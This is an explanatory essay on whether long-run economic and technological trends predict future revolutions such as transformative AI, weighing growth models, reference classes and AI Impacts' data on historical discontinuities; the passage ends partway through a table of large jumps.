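# Is the past a good guide to future technological revolutions? Long-run trends, paradigm shifts and the shortage of AI data

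## What does it mean for the past to predict a technological revolution?

A technological revolution is a change in technology large enough to alter how most of an economy or society works, as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasters have no agreed method for telling when another one is coming. Some treat the long record of past change as the best guide available. Others think computing, the internet and artificial intelligence (AI) have changed the odds of another revolution, so the older record is now misleading.

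The argument for relying on the historical record is that almost every generation has had inventions that seemed to break with the past, along with a plausible story about why. Those stories mostly turned out too dramatic. New machines took decades to spread, and extrapolating the existing trend would usually have given a better forecast. On this view, a new story should count for little even if it is plausible, because the earlier ones were too.

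But a historical record only shows the effects of the causes at work at the time. Someone in 1700 with perfect accounts of the previous thousand years would have found no Industrial Revolution in them. If the causes have changed, the years before the change are weak evidence about the years after it. Machines that help invent new machines look like such a change.

Two publications from April 2025 set the terms of the current debate. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, groups AI with electricity and the internet. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, AI systems take over AI research and then improve very quickly. A year later, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) still framed the whole dispute as whether AI is "normal".

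### Improvement, jumps and social effect

People who argue about whether the past predicts technological revolutions often conflate three questions: how fast a technology improves on some measure, whether it makes a sudden advance that would have taken many years at the earlier rate (a discontinuity), and how much society changes as a result. Knowing the answer to any one of these is surprisingly little help in answering the others.

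In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, AI Futures Project expects progress to be extremely fast but without any jumps. Growth can be very fast and still continuous. The group compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is hardly higher than the point a millimetre away. Even strong evidence that jumps are rare would therefore do little to weaken this forecast.

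Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, expect slow social effects even if AI's capabilities keep advancing rapidly, because benefits and harms arise when people deploy a technology, and deployment has its own obstacles. Narayanan's slides in *AI as Normal Technology* divide the process into four stages: new methods and capabilities, then products, then early adoption, then adaptation by the wider society. Each stage has its own measures, and whether change looks fast can depend on which measure one uses. For example, in a passage quoted by the AI Futures Project, Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, but this use made up between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours.

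Kokotajlo's own forecasts are an example of the past being a good guide to technology but a poor one to its social impacts. In August 2021, before ChatGPT, he published "What 2026 looks like", which described the next five years. *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier 2026) described the predictions as "frighteningly accurate". Narayanan and Kapoor, his opponents, agree about the technology, but say that his predictions about social impacts were "overall not directionally correct" and that he conceded this in a discussion with one of them. Scott Alexander, his *AI 2027* co-author, lists one miss in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, where he notes that a predicted rise in AI-generated propaganda did not happen.

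The likely explanation is that only the technical side had a record to work from. By 2021 researchers could plot years of test results for successive AI models. Nobody had comparable data on what happens to politics when persuasive text costs almost nothing, because that had never happened before. This is only one forecast, and a propaganda wave could still come.

Confusing the questions also weakens arguments. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of a non sequitur, because even if AI's impacts arrive gradually at first, it does not follow that AI will resemble past technologies in the end. The logic is right, since a slow start does not limit the eventual size of an effect. But the objection has less force against Narayanan and Kapoor because they base their thesis on the causal chain between capability and impact, and decline to say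 what happens beyond a certain horizon.

### Two ways of using the record

Trend extrapolation means forecasting by fitting a curve to past values and continuing it. It needs only one data series, such as the price of computing. The other way to use the past is to compare the present case with similar ones. A reference class is the set of past cases used for that comparison, and a base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that class. Forecasters take the outside view when they rely on the record of similar cases and set aside the details of the present one, and the inside view when they reason from the causes at work in the present case.

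The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) drew this distinction in *Intuitive Prediction*. They contrasted an "internal approach", based on the parts of the problem at hand, with an "external approach", based on how long similar projects usually take. They attributed the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, to neglect of the external approach. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) use the name "inside view" in *Timid choices and bold forecasts*.

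In *The outside view*, Collins retells an example from Kahneman's own experience. While working on a textbook with a team, Kahneman asked an expert among them how similar teams had fared. The expert, who had just given a far shorter estimate for their own book, said that about 40% never finished and that he could think of no team that had finished in under seven years or over ten. Their book took eight. Kahneman, writing in McKinsey Quarterly, called the accuracy of the seven-to-ten-year range a fluke that should not count as evidence for the method. He claims only that a properly chosen reference class shows the approximate range to expect.

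The two views can also be combined, and Kahneman and Tversky give a formula. Start from the average of the class, then move toward the expert's own guess by a fraction ρ, the correlation between such guesses and actual outcomes:

estimate = class average + ρ × (guess − class average)

Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, books of its type average 4,000, and the editor can tell which of two manuscripts will sell better 80% of the time. That success rate gives a rough ρ of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800. People who disagree about future technological revolutions are disagreeing about the same quantity. Those who trust the record think stories about why this time is different have a ρ close to zero. Their opponents think they understand the causes well enough for ρ to be much higher.

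Kahneman and Tversky concede that their forecasting procedure is very unlikely to predict an exceptional outcome, meaning one beyond all previously observed values. They argue that a fallible forecaster can catch a few such outcomes only by wrongly predicting many others, which in most situations does more harm than good. A technological revolution is an exceptional outcome almost by definition. A forecaster who follows the procedure strictly will therefore be right in nearly every decade but miss the revolution. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm.

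The other caveat is that long-term forecasts, they write, always lack directly relevant records of outcomes. They class predicting the date of a cure for leukemia among problems that are "essentially unique". As a partial remedy, they suggest predicting a different quantity, since projects with incomparable costs may still have comparable percentage overruns. Similarly, measuring technological jumps in years of earlier progress lets us compare a jump in ships with one in explosives.

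The LessWrong entry *Inside/outside view* lists an essay that calls for banning the phrase "outside view" because its meaning has expanded too much. The narrow sense, predicting from a reference class of similar cases, is worth keeping because reference classes and trend lines both draw on the past but can point in opposite directions. Extrapolating AI's recent test scores suggests rapid change. Past general-purpose technologies (technologies such as electricity, which people use across most of the economy and which prompt further inventions) suggest slow change, if they are the right reference class for AI.

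### Curves that start alike

Extrapolating a trend requires choosing a curve, which is difficult. An exponential curve grows by a constant percentage in each period, so its doubling time stays the same. In superexponential growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking. An S-curve starts exponentially, passes an inflection point and levels off.

All three curves in the table below start at 1 and double, or very nearly double, in the first period. Each doubling in the superexponential column takes 2% less time than the one before. The S-curve has a ceiling of 1,000.

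| Period | Exponential | Superexponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 16.0 | 17.5 | 15.8 |
| 6 | 64 | 80 | 60 |
| 8 | 256 | 396 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,113 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 12,281 | 804 |

After four periods the quantity has grown about sixteenfold, and the highest column exceeds the lowest by about a tenth, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide. By period 12 the highest is fifteen times the lowest. The S-curve's ceiling is just as hard to detect early, because raising it from 1,000 to 2,000 would only change the value at period 4 from 15.8 to 15.9. The superexponential column cannot continue indefinitely. Its shrinking doubling times add up to 50 periods, at which point the formula gives infinity, so anyone who projects such a curve must expect something to interrupt it.

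Forecasters who extrapolate from past trends have predicted both too much growth and too little. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes an example of each. The historian Henry Adams used the doubling rate of coal extraction to predict in 1909 that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Theodore Modis, who has fitted many S-curves, used internet adoption in the early 2000s to project a plateau at around 72% of people. In the United States the figure is now near 92%. Modis had called his forecast notional, and he was surely right that adoption has a ceiling, but his estimate of it was too low.

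### Hume's problem

The choice of curve raises an older problem, which the Scottish philosopher David Hume set out in the eighteenth century. Any inference from past to future assumes that the future will resemble the past. Logic alone cannot prove this assumption, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. Arguing from experience that the future has always resembled the past, and so will continue to, is circular because it relies on the same assumption. So no run of regular data, however long, proves that the next value will fit.

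This problem applies equally to every forecast. Someone who expects steady growth assumes that a past pattern will continue, and so does someone who expects AI to keep doubling its abilities. Governments and investors can't avoid the problem by refusing to forecast, because they will act on some expectation anyway.

Forecasters must still choose which regularity to project, and the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s that the data do not determine that choice either. For example, "the doubling time is constant", "the doubling time is shrinking" and "the quantity is approaching a ceiling" all fit the table through period 4 about equally well. Forecasters need a further reason to prefer one: a known limit, a cause that explains the pattern, or a trend that has already survived a paradigm shift (a change in a field's basic methods). Such reasons can be stronger or weaker, though none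 is proof.

### Transformationalists and skeptics

Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, think this kind of choice explains most of the disagreement over AI. They focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence across a range of tasks, and they divide the people in the debate into two camps.

Transformationalists believe that AGI is coming soon and will transform society. In the strong form of this belief, the transformation is inevitable. Fisher and Severini's main example is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who accepts that each technology follows an S-curve but argues that successive technologies together produce endless exponential growth. In the weak form, the transformation is only probable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for instance, says it depends on current trends continuing and on superintelligence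 being feasible.

Skeptics doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations. Weak skeptics are willing to make long-range forecasts but dispute the rate or the model. Modis, for example, says Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of an S-curve for an exponential. Strong skeptics think that nobody can make meaningful long-range forecasts, or that shorter-range ones deserve priority. Fisher and Severini count the philosopher Margaret Boden as a strong skeptic and consider the economist Daron Acemoglu close to being one, because he limited his estimate of AI's impact to ten years.

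They conclude from this that the debate consists mainly of "subjective, philosophical disagreements over the history and future of technological change". They think it depends on whether non-biological intelligence is possible, what time frame suits a forecast, and whether technology will grow exponentially, none of which can be proven scientifically.

Much of this is right. Kurzweil has said that he and Modis disagree only about how long the curves will take to level off, and the table shows why early data might never settle that disagreement. But the conclusion is too sweeping, and Fisher and Severini's own evidence counts against it. On the question of exponential growth, they cite economists who estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, a measurement that bears on the answer. The camps also fit the current disputants only loosely. The AI Futures Project bases its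 case on a specific mechanism, AI that speeds up AI research, which doesn't require believing in a long historical exponential. Researchers can check whether that mechanism is strong, weak or absent.

Data can also help answer other questions. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes five tests for whether AI has left the pattern of earlier technologies. They include whether simple models still predict AI performance, whether systems improve themselves without human oversight, and whether labour markets and law adapt within years or break down within months. The paper sets no thresholds, so people could still disagree about how to interpret a result. A survey of predictions for 2025, described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, separated AI improvement from social effects. About half the questions concerned scores on benchmarks, the standard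 tests for AI systems, and the rest concerned real-world impacts such as revenue and cyberattacks.

Even a question that data can settle may not be settled soon. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, authors from both sides agreed that AI systems might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but disagreed about what such scores would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AIs in many jobs for at least another 50 years, while the three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates between 2030 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything people can. At a workshop that July, members of both groups spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term and found none.

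## Does long-run economic growth point to steady change or to another revolution?

Economic output is the longest numerical record that bears on technological revolutions. Any such revolution should eventually change how much an economy produces, and economic historians have estimated production going back thousands of years. But the trend in these estimates depends on when the series starts.

Growth looks steady if the record starts in the nineteenth century. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years. In the United States, it has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, according to Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. Because population growth is slowing and poorer countries can catch up only once,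 the conventional forecast is that world economic growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less during this century.

Growth accelerates if the series starts two thousand years ago or earlier. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists the doublings of world output, using estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong. The first doubling after the year 0 took about 1,000 years. Later ones took roughly 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, the last ending in 1975. Someone who extended that sequence in 1975 would have expected the economy to double every few years well before 2000.

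One record measures income per person in rich countries and the other measures the total output of the world, but this difference doesn't reconcile the forecasts. A world economy growing at 2.5% a year takes 28 years to double.

### One formula for both

Let Y be output and g its growth rate, and suppose that

g = aY^B

where a is a constant and B says how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. If B = 0, the growth rate is a whatever the size, which is ordinary exponential growth. If B is above 0, a larger economy grows faster. The usual name for this is hyperbolic growth, and it is the kind of superexponential growth that most of the literature on long-run output discusses.

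Roodman estimates B at 0.55. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by 46% (2^0.55 is about 1.46), so the next doubling takes only 68% as long. Suppose growth is 3% a year today. The first doubling takes about 19 years, the next 13, then 9, then 6, and the times again add up to a finite total. Output reaches infinity after

1/(B × g) = 1/(0.55 × 0.03) ≈ 61 years.

Over the same 61 years, plain 3% growth multiplies output about sixfold.

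| Years from now | Output at a steady 3% | Output if B = 0.55 | Growth rate if B = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3% |
| 20 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 4.5% |
| 40 | 3.3 | 7.1 | 8.8% |
| 50 | 4.5 | 24 | 17% |
| 60 | 6.0 | 4,300 | 300% |

After twenty years, the accelerating economy is only about 14% larger than the steady one, though its growth rate is already 50% higher. Nearly all of the difference between them appears in the last two decades.

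Output cannot become infinite, so the formula must stop working before year 61. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues made the same point in 1960, apparently as a joke. They fitted a hyperbolic curve to two thousand years of population estimates and announced that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The curve matched the historical data, but population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by about half.

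The infinity doesn't show how the formula will fail. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), his less technical account, Roodman considers several possibilities. One is that history need not repeat itself. Another is that the formula assumes each innovation spreads around the globe instantly, whereas real innovations take time to adopt. Adding realistic delays removes the infinity but still allows very large numbers. The formula also ignores natural resources. When Roodman simulated an economy that uses up a stock of resources as it grows, output exploded and then collapsed.

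An impossible endpoint is not enough reason to dismiss the accelerating path, because exponential growth also gives impossible results if it continues for long enough. The date at which the path reaches infinity doesn't set a deadline, because growth could stop at ten times today's output or at a thousand times.

### More people, more ideas

A good fit is weak evidence that a pattern will continue, so it matters whether anything would make larger economies grow faster. Kremer (1993) proposed a two-part mechanism for this in *Population Growth and Technological Change*.

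The first part is that an idea costs the same to invent however many people use it, and one person's use doesn't leave less of it for others. If each person has some fixed chance of inventing something useful, then twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. Technology therefore improves at a rate proportional to population. The second part comes from Thomas Malthus, who thought that population rises until it reaches the limit that the available technology can feed. Better technology raises that limit, and population grows to meet it. Together, these assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to its level, which is the formula above with population in place of output and B = 1.

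Kremer tested this on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. For each additional billion people, annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher. Growth averaged 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1, 0.073% from then until 1600, and about 2% in the 1960s. Kremer also found that the calendar year was almost useless for predicting population growth, which suggests that the relationship doesn't appear merely because both quantities rose over time.

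He also compared societies that had no technological contact with each other before 1500. Those with more land, and so more people at the start, had faster technological change. This comparison is valuable because it draws on several separate histories rather than one history of the whole world, and because it doesn't require knowing how many people were alive in 5000 BC.

### Roodman's simulations

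Kremer used population, but Roodman, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used world output because he wanted a measure closer to the capacity to innovate. His series starts in 10,000 BC at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, which is 4 million people living on $400 a year each, and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019.

Roodman's main addition was randomness. Ordinary curve fitting treats a shock such as the Black Death as a stray point, but in his model a shock changes the size of the economy and therefore its later growth. If someone had invented the wheel a thousand years earlier, for example, everything that followed would have come earlier too. He fitted the model to the data and simulated 10,000 futures starting from 2019. In the median simulation, the economy reached infinite size in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. The estimated chance that it would never reach infinite size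 was about 1 in 10^69.

A probability like that isn't credible, and Roodman doesn't claim it is. It accounts for random shocks and imprecise estimates of the model's parameters, but not for the possibility that the model has the wrong form. His own checks suggest that the form is wrong. When he fitted the model to data up to 1700 and used it to forecast 1820, actual output was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. In the same exercise, output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile. Since 1990, output has repeatedly been near the bottom of the forecast range. If the model were right, these percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100.

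With B = 0.55, the formula reaches infinity in 2047 only if the world economy was growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. The economy had doubled since 2000, which is only about 3.7% a year, and using that rate in the formula moves the date to around 2069. Roodman's model gives the earlier date because it calculates the growth rate from the size of the economy, not from recent growth. His 2047 is closer to an estimate of when the economy would have reached infinity on its earlier path than to a forecast from its current state.

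His theoretical argument is harder to dismiss. It starts with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, the economy invests enough to double all four. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, to 4. With four times as much to invest, the economy adds 4 units to each input in the next generation, raising it from 2 to 6. Tripling every input multiplies output by 3 × 3, from 4 to 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

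Textbook growth models produce steady growth because they assume it. Robert Solow, who developed the best-known one in the 1950s, had labour and technology grow at fixed rates that output does not affect. Roodman concludes that the real puzzle is why income per person in the leading economies has grown so steadily for the last 200 years, because nobody has a theory for that as simple as the theory for acceleration. This is a fair objection to treating steady growth as the natural default. Still, the steady trend can be a better guide to the future than the earlier acceleration, which is easier to explain but has stopped.

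### Hanson's growth modes

Growth may also never have accelerated smoothly. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) treats the past two million years as three periods of roughly exponential growth, each of which gave way to a much faster one. In Hanson's preferred version, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry. The actual economy has never doubled that fast for long, which Hanson attributes to a slow transition from farming to industry that was only about half complete in 2020. The model's average error was 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best smooth hyperbola.

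Growth was thus about 250 times faster under farming than under hunting, and about 140 times faster under industry than under farming. Hanson calculated that if another mode brought a similar speed-up, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In a later Overcoming Bias blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he predicted more loosely that within a century or so the economy will change, over about five years, to a mode in which it doubles every month or faster.

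Hanson called the narrow range "remarkably precise", but it is far too precise. His series has 54 data points covering two million years, but only two changes of mode, which are the relevant observations here. The sizes of those two speed-ups could be similar by chance. If the size of each speed-up is treated as a random draw from a bell curve (on a logarithmic scale), the standard 95% range for the next draw, given only those two, runs from a doubling time of about an hour and a half to one of seven years, which would be no speed-up at all.

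Hanson partly addresses this by adding a third case, the change from the slow growth of animal brains to the growth of human hunting populations, which happens to show a similar speed-up. This narrows the range to about four days to seven weeks. But almost all of that gain in precision depends on putting brain evolution in the same reference class as the steam engine. Even then, the calculation only estimates how fast a new mode would grow if there is one.

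The forecast also depends on the choice of equation. When Hanson simply added exponentials together, he needed four of them, and the next doubling time could be anything from 18 days to four years. The date of the next change is no more certain. If each mode lasts for as much growth as the earlier ones did, his preferred version gives 1976 or 1996. A different way of counting gives 2067 or 2075.

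Two past transitions don't settle how likely another one is, because the estimate depends on whether we count years or doublings of world output. Two transitions in the last 10,000 years imply about a 2% chance per century. But by Hanson's figures, world output has doubled about 26 times since hunting populations began to grow. At the recent pace of about one doubling every 20 years, a century contains five doublings, and two transitions in 26 doublings imply roughly a one in three chance of another in that time. Someone who thinks revolutions come from invention will prefer to count doublings, since people in a larger economy make more attempts per year. But the choice depends on a theory of what causes revolutions, and the record is too short to test it.

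### How good are the ancient numbers?

Everything so far relies on the estimates of ancient output and population. Garfinkel (2020) examined their sources in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* and concluded that most of the estimates are extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

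Fairly small errors in the population estimates could remove the acceleration. Kremer's table gives 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, so growth rose from 0.037% a year before the year 1 to 0.061% after it. If the true figure for the year 1 was 255 million, which is 50% higher, growth instead slowed from 0.042% to 0.034%. Nobody can rule out an error of that size. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who defends the accelerating picture in a long reply to Garfinkel, accepts the point and thinks the real errors could easily be larger.

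Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he argues that there is almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. A single change from slow to fast growth fits the data at least as well, and it fits the best-grounded archaeological data slightly better.

Christiano objects that a series of separate exponentials has more adjustable parameters than a smooth curve, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. He also argues that the data after 1500, which are the best available, show growth speeding up more or less continuously, whereas separate exponentials would predict long periods of constant growth rates. Garfinkel replies that a transition lasting several centuries need not look like a clean switch between exponentials, and that crops from the Americas gave population a one-off boost in the same period, which makes the curve harder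 to interpret. This seems right, so the post-1500 data can't decide between the two views, since both expect acceleration during those centuries. They differ over the millennia before 1500, where the data are bad.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested the wrong hypothesis. Garfinkel mostly asks whether the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy, which means B = 1, as in Kremer's simple model. But output goes to infinity for any B above 0, so rejecting B = 1 doesn't rule out acceleration. Roodman's estimate of 0.55 is well below 1 and still implies that output goes to infinity.

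He is right about the logic, but in practice the size of B matters nearly as much as its sign, because the time to infinity is inversely proportional to B. At 3% growth, B = 1 gives 33 years and B = 0.55 gives 61, but B = 0.05 gives about 670 years, which is hard to distinguish from steady growth over any period that matters to a government or investor. When Garfinkel fitted the exponent to population figures up to 1700, he got a range from about −0.2, which implies a slowdown, to 0.5, which implies a dramatic acceleration. He put little weight on the result, given the quality of the data, and the same caution is reasonable for all estimates of B from before the Industrial Revolution.

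If Garfinkel is right, we can't rely on the smooth curve or the dates that people have derived from it. But his conclusion gives only limited support to those who expect steady growth. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, part of a series arguing that this century could be the most important in history, points out that nobody disputes that the industrial period is far shorter than the ones before it and has far faster growth. If that happened because a new mode of growth appeared, whether another might appear is still an open question. The post concedes that its case for explosive growth would be somewhat weaker without smooth acceleration before it. The case would probably be weaker than the post concedes, since a forecast based on new modes has only Hanson's two transitions as evidence.

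### What changed around 1960

The acceleration of economic growth in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries did not last. Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) plots the doubling time of the world economy against the date and finds a nearly straight line that would have reached zero early in the twenty-first century. The economy left that line in 1960. The doubling that ended in 1975 took 15 years, the next took 20, and the one after that took longer.

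Kremer's mechanism suggests why. For most of history, extra output fed extra people, and extra people had extra ideas. In the simple version of his model, population adjusts to new technology at once, so nobody gets richer. In the more realistic version, population takes time to catch up, incomes creep upwards, and beyond a certain income people start having fewer children. Worldwide, women had an average of about five children each in the early 1950s and about two and a half by the late 2010s. Output kept rising, but it no longer turned into people at the old rate, and so one link in the chain from output to ideas was broken. (Ideas may also have become harder to find, which would slow growth further.)

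Davidson makes the same argument about the whole period. Over the last 10,000 years, societies could build up labour, capital and technology by producing more, which explains why growth accelerated. Once richer societies stopped having more children, higher output no longer increased labour, and growth steadied. On this account, the two records at the start of this section are consistent because they come from before and after a structural break, a date at which the process behind a series changes and the earlier trend no longer applies.

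Kremer saw this break when his statistics could barely detect it. For 1980, his fitted line predicts population growth of 2.3% a year, but the actual figure was 1.8%. A standard test on his preferred regression found little evidence of a break at 1970, as one might expect with only two data points after that date. Kremer nevertheless judged that this slowdown differed in kind from earlier ones. Wars, plagues and collapsing dynasties had pushed population below the trend before, but this time the cause was rising income, which he had no reason to expect to reverse. He was right, and his judgment is a good example of using the inside view to identify a change well before it was clear from the trend data.

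Roodman is less sure that the change is permanent, because earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation and a century-long pause would hardly show on a graph covering ten thousand years. But a pause that long would make any forecast for the next few decades wrong if it assumed acceleration.

Modern growth may not even have been exponential. Economists usually assume that total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain, grows by a constant percentage. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) compares this with growth by a constant amount, and finds strong evidence for constant amounts across countries and periods. Professional forecasters' predictions also fit constant amounts better. As productivity rises, a constant amount becomes a smaller percentage of it. One extra point is 2% when productivity is 50 and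 1% when it is 100. In the growth formula, with productivity in place of output, this means B = −1.

If productivity growth is additive, extending the modern trend gives slower growth than the conventional forecast. But the additive rule has its own version of the infinity problem, because extending it backwards gives zero productivity at some past date. The yearly increment must therefore once have been smaller, so a forecaster who relies on the rule has to assume that whatever raised the increment won't happen again.

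### Could AI restore the feedback?

If growth stopped accelerating because higher output no longer led to more people, it could accelerate again if something else turned output into ideas. AI is the obvious candidate. A richer society can buy more computers even though it doesn't have more children. If those computers do research as well as people, more output would again mean more researchers. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also raises the possibility that human fertility might not limit growth where machines can substitute for human labour. It takes no position on whether the long accelerating trend or the recent stagnant one deserves more weight.

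The argument assumes only that ideas come from whatever does research and that AI can do research. Its main attraction is that it does not depend on ancient population figures. According to the Cold Takes post, most growth models imply explosive growth if AI fully automates both research and the production of goods. The post's author thinks fully automating research alone would be enough. Davidson defines explosive growth as growth of more than 30% a year in the world economy, which would double output in under three years. In the web edition of his report, published by Open Philanthropy, he calls such growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain".

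Much depends on whether AI automates research fully or only in part. Suppose a research project takes 100 days of work and AI does 90 of them instantly. The other 10 days still need people, so the project can go at most ten times faster, however good the AI is at its share. If AI can do only half of the work, the project can go at most twice as fast. The remaining tasks might be running clinical trials, building equipment, or deciding which results to believe.

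A bottleneck of this kind changes the shape of growth as well as its speed. Making research ten times faster in one step raises a in the formula, so the economy grows faster but at a steady rate. Raising B requires each increase in output to produce a further increase in research. That wouldn't happen if a fixed number of people did the last tenth of the work, because buying more computers wouldn't speed up their part. For acceleration to continue, the share of work that needs people has to keep shrinking. Two economists could therefore agree that AI will greatly speed up research but disagree about whether growth will explode, because they disagree about the last few tasks that need people. Physical limits also slow growth, since new ideas take time to spread and factories take time to build.

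Growth statistics would probably not show early on whether another revolution had begun. Christiano gives the example of an automated sector that doubles every year or two inside an otherwise ordinary economy. If it doubles every 18 months, it grows about 59% a year. When it makes up 0.1% of the economy, it adds 0.06 percentage points to overall growth, far less than the usual revisions to the figures. At 1% of the economy it adds 0.6 points, which a mild boom could also explain. About five years later it reaches 10% and adds 6 points. Hanson similarly expected that any new growth mode could exist on a small scale for a long time before it noticeably affected the economy as a whole.

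## How often has a technology jumped ahead of its trend?

Economic output reflects the combined effect of thousands of technologies, so a sudden advance in one may not show up in the total. Records for single technologies, such as the fastest Atlantic crossing or the tallest building, show these advances more clearly. Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected such records to see how often technologies had jumped ahead of their trends, as a starting point for judging whether AI might do the same.

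### Converting a jump into years

The researchers began with about ninety suggestions of technologies or trends that might have jumped. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, many came from questions they asked on Facebook and Quora and from a bounty they offered for good examples, and others came from searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. They then looked for measures with historical data. For example, the cotton gin, a machine that removes seeds from cotton, might show a jump in cotton cleaned per worker per day, in the cost of cleaning it, or in neither. They did not finish investigating about fifty of the suggestions, some of which they never started.

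For each new record, the researchers estimated the earlier rate of progress, nearly always treating progress as linear or exponential. They used the average rate between the start of the current trend and the last record before the new one. They started a new trend if progress seemed to have sped up, but only after two fast records in a row. They then calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate the new record represented, and subtracted the years that had actually passed.

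Suppose the speed record for some kind of vehicle was 100 km/h in 1900, 140 km/h in 1920 and 250 km/h in 1925. The earlier rate was 2 km/h per year, so at that rate the gain of 110 km/h would have taken 55 years. It took five, so this is a 50-year jump. If we instead assume exponential growth, the earlier rate was about 1.7% a year, the same gain would have taken 34 years, and the jump is 29 years.

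The size of a jump therefore depends on the earlier trend as much as on the invention. If speeds had been rising by only 0.2 km/h per year, the same record would be a 545-year jump. When nobody has tried to improve a measure for centuries, a new attempt can produce an enormous jump.

AI Impacts counted jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and called those of at least a hundred years large. It called a jump robust if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from an established trend, because surprises are common when the earlier data are sparse or erratic.

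### The atomic bomb

Explosives can be compared by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same job as one kilogram of the explosive. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports that explosives went from about 0.5 to 2 on this measure over roughly a thousand years, and then the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500. The earlier rise was two doublings, or one every 500 years. At that rate, the roughly 11 doublings from 2 to 4,500 would have taken about 5,600 years.

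AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses fuller data and puts the jump at about 7,000 years. A straight line through my rounded figures would give three million. The exact number is therefore nearly meaningless, but the jump was still more than 3,000 years under all the other reasonable trends that AI Impacts tried.

The jump may disappear if we measure cost instead. In 2014 dollars, making one more atomic bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920. Including development, the early bombs cost an average of about $111,000 per ton.

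These figures leave out every cost of a conventional bomb except the explosive. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, also notes that a nuclear weapon needs one plane, while the equivalent in small bombs needs many planes and crews. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that the wartime atomic bombs cost about as much per death as firebombing, even with the cost of the Manhattan Project included, and that by 1950 nuclear weapons were about ten times cheaper. A tenfold fall within five years is fast, but much less dramatic than 7,000 years of progress at once.

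### The ten largest clear jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 37 trends, or 38 in some of the group's summaries. Ten events caused robust jumps of more than 100 years ahead of trend, and another five, including the Eiffel Tower and the Burj Khalifa, caused robust jumps of 10 to 100 years. A further 48 events caused jumps of at least ten years, but these are less certain because the earlier trend was unclear. The jump sizes below come from the same investigation.

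| Event | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Highest altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
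| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
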